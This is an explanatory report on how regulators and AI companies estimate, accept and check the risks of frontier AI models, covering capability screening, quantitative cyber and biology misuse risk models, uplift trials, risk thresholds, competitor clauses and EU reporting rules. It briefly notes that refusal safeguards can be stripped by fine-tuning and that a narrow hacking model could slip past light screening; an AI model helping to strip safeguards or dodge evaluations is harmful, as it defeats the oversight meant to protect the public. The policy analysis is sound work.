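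To keep costs down, all general-purpose models would first go through a relatively cheap set of ability tests, along with tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model would go on to expensive safety tests if it scored above an ability threshold set by experts, showed warning signs, or was meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. Vanschoren suggests updating the benchmarks every six months.

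The light first round of testing looks for warning signs of manipulation and loss of control, but not for skill with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A small model trained specifically for hacking could score poorly on general ability, show none of these warning signs and avoid further testing, even though the second trigger exists partly because of such models. Adding short cyber and biology tests to the first round would help.

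Safety benchmarks are also less mature than ability tests. Many models fail more than 10% of the prompts in AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, so under a strict pass mark a large share of the market could be labelled a systemic risk. A model that refuses harmful requests would do well on such a benchmark even if an attacker could later remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Allowing a good safety score to cancel the label would mean indirectly accepting the argument that safeguards can exempt a model, which the Commission rejects. It would be safer to use the benchmarks only to add models to the list, not to remove them.

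## How the size of a risk is estimated

Once a model comes under the rules, its developer has to estimate how much harm it could do. Test scores alone are not enough, because the harm also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how well their targets defend themselves and what a successful attack costs. A risk model combines these factors in a chain of events from a hazard, such as an AI model's hacking skill, to a harm, such as a factory standing idle for a week, with a probability or a quantity at each link.

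### From a scenario to a number

A modeller starts with a scenario: who attacks whom, and how. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Take an invented example. Twenty criminal groups each make two attempts a year to shut down a large company, and each success costs $50 million. If 1% of attempts succeed, the expected loss is

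20 × 2 × 0.01 × $50 million = $20 million a year

Suppose a new AI model triples the success rate, from 1% to 3%. The expected loss then rises from $20 million to $60 million a year. The additional $40 million is due to the model's uplift, which is the amount by which a model raises someone's chance of carrying out a harmful task.

The expected loss is an average, and the actual loss in any single year will differ from it. At a success rate of 1%, there is a 67% chance that all 40 attempts in a year fail and cause no loss. At 3%, that chance falls to 30%.

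The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs. The table shows the estimated losses, in millions of dollars a year, when one input is changed at a time.

| Invented inputs | Loss without the model | Loss with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 200 groups instead of 20 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Success rate with the model is 30% instead of 3% | 20 | 600 | 580 |
| The model also attracts 20 more groups | 20 | 120 | 100 |

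A tenfold error in the number of criminal groups makes every estimated loss ten times too large or too small, but the estimated harm still triples with the AI model. A modeller who knows little about the number of groups may therefore be right about that ratio, though not about whether the extra harm is $40 million or $400 million. A tenfold error in the success rate with the AI model changes the ratio as well.

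### What the Code asks for

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree to analyse each systemic risk they have identified. The analysis has five elements, which may overlap:

- The company gathers information that does not depend on its model, for instance from incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts.
- It evaluates the model with methods such as benchmarks, simulated attacks and trials with people, including open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour.
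- It models the risk, building on scenarios it has already written.
- It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
- It keeps monitoring the model after release, for example through user feedback, incident reports and rewards for people who find flaws. It also gives outside evaluators free access, in most cases including a version with the fewest safeguards.

The company must then report its estimates to the AI Office and compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from its full abilities.

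The Code lets a company choose the form of its estimate. The company may give a word such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or ranges of probability and damage in euros. The company must use at least state-of-the-art methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and produce estimates that nobody can compare.

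### Incident data, benchmarks and expert judgement

Murray and colleagues' study shows how much judgement goes into each input. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing emails sent by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. For each, they first estimated a baseline, the risk when attackers get little or no help from AI.

In the scenario they document most fully, a criminal gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom, hoping for about $100,000. Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so Murray and colleagues worked one out from industry reports:

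1. They assumed about 700 "affiliates", criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply.
2. About 200 of these would be ten-person gangs.
3. About 40% of the gangs, or 80, would go after companies of this size.
4. About 40% of those, or 32, would both steal and encrypt data.
5. About 29% of those would get in through a software flaw, which leaves roughly ten gangs.

The plausible range for the number of gangs was one to 40. Three rough methods gave different figures for the number of attempts per gang. The staff time an attack takes implied 150 a year, past successes implied 350, and the steady income a gang needs implied 400. The final estimate was 200, with a range of 75 to 500. The total is 75 attempts a year if both inputs are at the bottom of their ranges, and 20,000 if both are at the top. Ransomware is a common crime with many victims, so the inputs for an attack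 that has never happened would be even less reliable.

One estimate of a cyberattack's chance of success divides the attack into nine steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The most likely values for success at each step were 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 65% for spreading to other machines. The other five steps had values between 80% and 90%. Multiplying all nine gives the attack about a 6% chance of success.

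Multiplying the most likely values together gives only a rough estimate, because it leaves out the uncertainty in each value. Murray and colleagues instead fitted a range of values to each input, drew one value at random from each range, calculated the loss and repeated the process many times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible losses as well as an average.

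The researchers next estimated how AI changes each input. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model that can do a particular task and all the easier ones. When they ran the final simulations in October 2025, they put the best results at 55% of tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

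No data set links benchmark scores to crime, so the researchers had to rely on experts' estimates. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each input, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such sets from each expert.

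Expert judgement has weaknesses. One participant gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. Some experts widened their ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, but others hardly did.

Because the work was so slow, human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply along the chain, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'.

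AI at its October 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. No single factor explained the increases. The estimates rose considerably further with an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, which is probably closer to today's frontier.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values that had pulled up the baseline's average. A regulator who saw only the result might conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous, even though part of the fall came from this flaw in the method. The researchers advise against using the exact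 numbers for decisions.

### Trials with people

An uplift trial can replace some of this guesswork with measurement. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without an AI model, then compare how many complete a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory skills that could help someone make a biological weapon.

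One study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. All could use ordinary websites, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous content. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

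The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached that step. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range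 of 0.74 to 2.62.

In the invented example, a multiplier of 1.4 would raise the expected loss from $20 million to $28 million. At the low end of the range, the expected loss would fall by about $5 million, and at the high end it would rise by about $32 million. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one.

The result may also not hold for newer models. Developers had already released some by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and materials, and a model that got these right might remove an important obstacle. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in handling equipment.

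Tests on a computer are easier to repeat, so they can follow new models more closely. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a 2026 trial in which ten people without a scientific background answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. But such a trial leaves out the manual work that most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at.

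### How a Bayesian network uses new evidence

A regulator who receives a new test result needs a way to work out how much it should change the estimate. One way is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each node. Here is another invented example, with three nodes:

test result ← model's ability → success of an attack

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has an ability that would help attackers. If it does, it passes a test 90% of the time, and attackers who use it succeed in 3% of attempts. If it doesn't, it still passes 10% of the time by luck or a shortcut, and attackers succeed in 1% of attempts. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is

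(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

The last column of the table uses the same 40 attempts a year and $50 million per success as before.

| Test result | Chance the model has the ability | Chance an attempt succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 20% | 1.4% | $28 million |
| Pass | 69% | 2.4% | $48 million |
| Fail | 3% | 1.05% | $21 million |

The network shows how much a test result should change the estimate, even when the test is unreliable. If the tester's elicitation was weak, the modeller can lower the 90% figure. The modeller can also add nodes for incidents, safeguards or the strength of a target's defences.

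*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks because they can combine very different kinds of evidence and show the uncertainty. Its case study is AI-assisted phishing.

Networks also have technical limits. A standard network cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, while one with ten causes needs them for 1,024. Experts can struggle to give even 50 estimates, so they are unlikely to give good ones for all 1,024 combinations.

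### Where the estimates fail

The paper on open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their most basic concern was that nobody can check AI risk models against real outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Data are poor even for ordinary cybercrime, because victims often don't report it, estimates of damage vary widely, and databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part.

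Researchers can still check parts of a risk model, although these checks don't prove that the final figure is right. They can compare one link in the model with the results of an uplift trial, or vary each input to see which ones most affect the estimate. They can also build several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and see where the results agree.

Attackers and defenders also change their behaviour. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt data, but now increasingly only steals it. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they thought attackers probably adopt AI faster. If defenders catch up, their estimates will be too high. As criminals start using AI routinely, researchers will find it harder to establish what those criminals could do without it.

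Estimates also leave out scenarios that nobody modelled. Nine kinds of cyberattack are a small part of what could go wrong, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds on the total risk. This matters more to a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough than to a company choosing which attack to defend against first. The gap between the estimated and total risk is probably widest for loss of control, where there are no past cases to base scenarios on.

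Most risk models also treat the steps leading to harm as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious code is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose an attack has five steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If all five depend on a single ability, so that they succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds 50% of the time.

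Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed, given that the previous one did. Modelling every connection between inputs would take a lot of work, since five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45.

Rare disasters can also account for most of the average loss without appearing in the data. In the example of the 20 criminal groups, suppose that one success in a thousand spreads out of control and costs $100 billion instead of $50 million. The average loss per success is then about $150 million, so the expected yearly loss triples. Even at the higher success rate of 3%, such a disaster would happen only about once in 830 years, so decades of accurate records would probably not include the event that accounts for two-thirds of the risk.

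Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not have properly accounted for such events, and recommend modelling them separately. They add that a decision-maker may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount. That figure is probably more useful for systemic risks, because a society can absorb many $50 million losses more easily than one $100 billion loss.

### Numbers or words

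Given all these problems, some of the workshop's participants doubted that more detailed models are worth building. A long calculation can seem more accurate than it is when its inputs are guesses, and small changes in those guesses can reverse the conclusion. People can also easily quote a figure such as $60 million from a technical report in a speech or a law without its range and assumptions, whereas a word like "high" is at least recognisable as a judgement. When AI models supply the estimates, a further worry is that developers are using AI to judge how dangerous AI is.

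Supporters of numerical estimates reply that verbal ones have the same weaknesses, which are just harder to see. Two assessors may agree that a model gives attackers "meaningful uplift" when one means a 10% improvement and the other a tenfold one. Writing down numbers lets them see that they disagree, and on which link. Murray and colleagues published their estimates partly so that other experts could dispute them. They also point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment, although those industries had far better data on failures than AI developers have.

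Numerical estimates also make it possible to value a safeguard. In the first invented example, suppose a safeguard keeps the model away from 16 of the 20 groups. Those 16 still succeed 1% of the time, while the other four succeed 3% of the time. The expected loss falls from $60 million to $28 million, so the safeguard is worth up to $32 million a year. If a company reports only that the risk has fallen from "high" to "moderate", nobody can tell whether a $10 million safeguard is worth its cost.

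How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its purpose. When a company compares two safeguards, many errors affect both estimates in the same way and largely cancel out. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of total damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Enforcing a limit on total risk requires much more accurate estimates, since one that is ten times too low could let a dangerous model through. Today's estimates are good enough to help choose between safeguards, but not to show by themselves that a model is safe.

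A range is usually better than a word or a single figure, and the Code allows companies to give one. If the success rate in the invented example is between 2% and 6%, a company could report a 55% to 92% chance of losing at least $50 million in a year. This range is wide, but an outside expert could check the arithmetic and challenge the inputs, and the company could narrow it as evidence comes in. The workshop's participants generally thought that companies should update their estimates when new evidence appears, such as a more capable model or an unfamiliar kind of attack, rather than wait for a fixed date.

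## How regulators decide how much risk is acceptable

Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a separate step from estimating it. British nuclear regulators have used numerical thresholds to make that decision for almost forty years. If accidents at a nuclear site give a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats the risk as unacceptable. Below 1 in 1,000,000, it treats the risk as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

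The legal meaning of "reasonably practicable" dates from a 1949 court ruling. An operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a new valve would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values each prevented death at £2 million. The benefit is £1 million, so the operator would normally have to buy the valve at £1.5 million, but not at £50 million.

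The numbers came from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. In 1987 its inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish what risk it considered tolerable so that the public could debate it, and the Executive did so the following year. It started from risks that people already lived with. Workers in the most dangerous trades, such as mining, faced a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000. The Executive made the limit for the public ten times stricter because a plant's neighbours have the risk imposed on them. A risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is similar to the risk of using gas and electricity at home. These numbers reflect judgements about what people will tolerate, and other societies could reasonably choose differently.

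The bands apply to one person's risk, so they work poorly for a harm that could reach everyone. If each of Britain's nearly 70 million people faced a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death each year, the expected number of deaths would be about 70 a year. That average could come from 70 separate fatal accidents every year, or from a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year that everyone dies at once. The nuclear regulator therefore has a separate target for accidents that kill 100 people or more. The upper level is 1 in 100,000 a year for each site, and the lower level is 1 in 10 million.

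### What frontier AI uses instead

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 states what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. SB 53 specifies a size of harm, but its only test of likelihood is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the safety policies of 12 companies and found none that sets a limit combining severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

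Companies use capability thresholds instead of a probability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes these as the points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards than earlier models.

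A company can test a model for an ability before release, but not for a yearly death rate. An ability is only one part of a risk, however. A company that sets a threshold and a matching safeguard has implicitly decided how much risk to accept, but people outside the company cannot see that amount.

### The Code's acceptance test

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns capability thresholds into a formal test with four steps.

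1. For each of the four named risks, the company defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. It may also take into account how the model tends to behave, or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.
2. The company explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps them acceptable.
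3. It applies these criteria to the model, leaving a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. This covers development and use as well as sale. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

The company must also say in advance which safeguards each tier will require and estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached.

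The Code requires a company to have a risk tier that its models have not yet reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a new one. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and Astra had no higher cyber level left to reach. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

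Measurability is harder to achieve. Several companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and they define it in very different ways:

- OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two alternatives. Either the company's models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.
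- Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. By September 2025, its framework referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

An outsider could at least try to check the first two. But even a precise definition can need changes. Anthropic revised its threshold in April and again in July 2026. Under the current version, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant because other factors slow it down.

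The safety margin has to allow for the chance that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its ability, and that the safeguards fail. Suppose a risk tier begins at 50% on a set of hacking tasks and a model scores 40%. If outside testers have previously scored up to 8 points higher with the company's models than its own testers did, and updates could add another 5, the true figure could soon be 53%. The company should therefore treat the tier as reached. It would also need a margin for safeguards, because if they block 99% of attacks in tests but only 95% in use, five times as many attacks get through as the tests suggested.

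The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Anthropic once used a fixed buffer, equal to a sixfold increase in scale, so that its tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. It dropped the figure in October 2024. Anthropic has said that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence.

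The company sets the tiers itself. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of adopting it. It must later submit a report that explains why each model's risks are acceptable, describes the safety margins, and lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the tiers in advance. But following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act, so the Office can still object that a tier is too high. It can base an objection on the requirements that the tiers be "appropriate" and the framework "state of the art", though neither requirement sets a numerical limit.

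### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A company can also defend a release by arguing that it adds little to existing risk. This added risk, called marginal risk, depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, gives as example baselines a world in which an attacker has no AI model and one with only the models of 2023. According to the brief, such comparisons are often appropriate because they show how much a model increases risk.

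In the earlier invented example, criminal groups cause losses of $20 million a year without AI and $60 million with a new model. The table adds invented figures for older models.

| Baseline | Yearly loss in the baseline | Yearly loss with the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $20 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| The models of 2023 | $25 million | $60 million | $35 million |
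| The company's previous model | $55 million | $60 million | $5 million |
| A rival's equally capable model without safeguards | $60 million | $60 million | Zero |

All four answers are correct, but the last two can mislead a regulator. If two equally dangerous models are on the market and criminals need only one, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent none of the $40 million in annual losses that the two models cause together.

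Using the previous model as the baseline creates a different problem. Suppose a company may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the risk of the one before. After ten releases, the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

although every release passed the test. After 25 releases it is almost 11 times the original. The same thing can happen between two companies if each allows itself 10% more risk than the other's latest model. A fixed baseline prevents this. If no model could exceed the risk of the first by more than 10%, the second increase would already fail, because the total would be 21%.

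The Code partly guards against such drift. It has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and it lets companies disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. Small increases could add up, because a new model can later serve as a reference itself. But the new model must first pass the full acceptance test, and if the company keeps its tiers fixed, the accumulated increases will eventually reach one. Drift is therefore a greater danger when a company can also move its tiers.

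Anthropic uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. A model meets its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it can replace experts who would be indispensable in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline stays the same even if a rival releases a dangerous model. Anthropic uses the moving baseline in its rules on competitors.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

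GovAI names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose frameworks consider risk relative to competitors' models, sometimes explicitly.

- If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", OpenAI wrote in April 2025. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, check that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.
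- Anthropic's policy of July 2026 sets out recommendations for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If the company relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.
- Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its marginal risk with competitors' models, according to Stelling and colleagues. The previous version had no such provision.
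- Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that merely matches a dangerous rival would not cross it.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. But the 2025 policy also said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people wrongly took the earlier promises as binding.

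Anthropic defends these clauses by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. A strict safeguard also burdens legitimate users, and it may prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage.

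The main objection to such clauses is that they can lower standards throughout the industry, since each company that lowers its own gives others a reason to follow. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. A company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and it benefits from judging them to be weak.

OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger but do not remove it. Once a rival's unsafe model has raised losses to $60 million, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards without increasing the total, so it would easily meet the condition about overall risk. The condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's protects better, but the least careful developer still determines how strong they must be.

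Anthropic has promised to delay a model capable of automating AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It has also promised a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

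These policies are voluntary, and companies write separate documents to satisfy the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's duties in the EU and California. The Code's acceptance test makes no exception for a competitor's behaviour, so a signatory cannot pass it by relying on the competitor clause in its own policy. The Code does use marginal risk in one place. A company need not protect a model against theft if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little.

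### Grading the companies' frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published their grades for the 12 companies that had released frameworks after promising to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six others, including Mistral, had made the same promise but not kept it.

The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "may" than for "will", and weighted it by importance. One or two researchers made the first assessment and two others reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

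| Area | Best company | Median | Combined best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere for each criterion. Across all four areas, it would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, especially in governance, where they could also learn from banks and nuclear operators. The score would still be low for analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

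Companies got some of their lowest scores on items that directly concern how much risk is acceptable. Every company scored below 25% for defining the risk it will tolerate, and almost none sought public or other outside guidance on it. None had a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Nine of the 12 scored zero on looking for unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

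The grades are based on companies' documents, which may differ from what the companies do. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share its test results. A company can also earn a good score for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The criteria describe an ideal drawn from industries with decades of experience, so a score of 34% does not mean that a company has done a third of what the law requires.

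Several frameworks have changed since. Anthropic's grade applies to its May 2025 policy, which has since been rewritten. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments now include explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it added a set of "tracked" capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the update an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reached a similar verdict on the industry, finding fuller frameworks with "weak teeth", some without numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

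### Limits set by society

A public body set Britain's nuclear risk limits after a public inquiry, whereas AI companies mostly set their own. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that they don't compete by lowering them. Outside bodies would then make the final decision instead of the companies, but they would still judge the strength of an argument rather than apply a numerical limit.

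Campos and colleagues, whose work supplied SaferAI's criteria, propose that a developer first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then work out which capability thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that limit. Lawmakers could set this limit themselves. SB 53 already defines the severity, so they would only need to add a probability.

Regulators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. Suppose they applied the nuclear regulator's upper level for large accidents, 1 in 100,000 a year, to each model. The 33 models that Epoch AI had confirmed above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025 could then pose a combined risk of about 1 in 3,000 a year. A limit on the total risk would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among competing companies.

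The strongest practical objection to a numerical risk limit is that nobody can yet measure compliance. To show from experience alone that a model's yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, with 95% confidence, a company would need about 300,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Nuclear operators could not show this from experience either, but unlike AI developers they can calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If a company estimated its yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, which covers the whole middle band of the nuclear regulator's scale for individuals.

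A fixed risk limit could still be useful, because a company that changed a threshold would have to explain why the new one still kept the risk below the limit, and outsiders could challenge its reasoning. But a rule that forbids release until a company proves it meets the limit would probably block every frontier model today. A looser rule would again rely on the judgement that the limit was supposed to replace.

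The nuclear duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would be easier to adopt than the numerical limits, because a regulator needs only a rough idea of what a safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents, not a reliable figure for the total risk. Anthropic already makes a similar but weaker promise. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model. A legal duty could require the safeguard before release, and a company could not avoid this duty simply by showing that its rivals had done less.

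## How regulators check what companies report

A regulator can enforce a safety duty only if it knows what a model can do and what its developer has done about the risks. Nearly all of this information comes from the developer. The EU, California and New York therefore require companies to write down how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. The three systems differ in who can read these documents and in what officials can do if they doubt them.

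### The paper trail in the EU

A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office three kinds of documents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules for each.

1. The safety framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risk, including its risk tiers. The company must finish it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing that model. It must review the framework at least once a year.
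2. The model report covers a single model. The company explains what the model can do, how it tested the model, which safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time of release, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months.
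3. A serious incident report explains what happened, what harm followed and how the company responded. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

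The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A company with poor monitoring can report an incident very late without missing a deadline, because the reporting period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved. Anthropic did not find one of its January 2026 break-ins until August, so even a five-day reporting period would have started seven months after the event.

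The model report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can read what the model did as well as its score. Suppose a scoring error affects 10% of the runs in a test. The chance that five samples include at least one affected run is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

The AI Office can ask for more samples, and with 50 the chance of including an affected run rises above 99%. If the error affects only 1% of runs, the chance with 50 samples is about 40%. Officials can use sampling to find common mistakes in a company's tests with little effort, but not to find problems the company never tested for.

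### Who signed the Code

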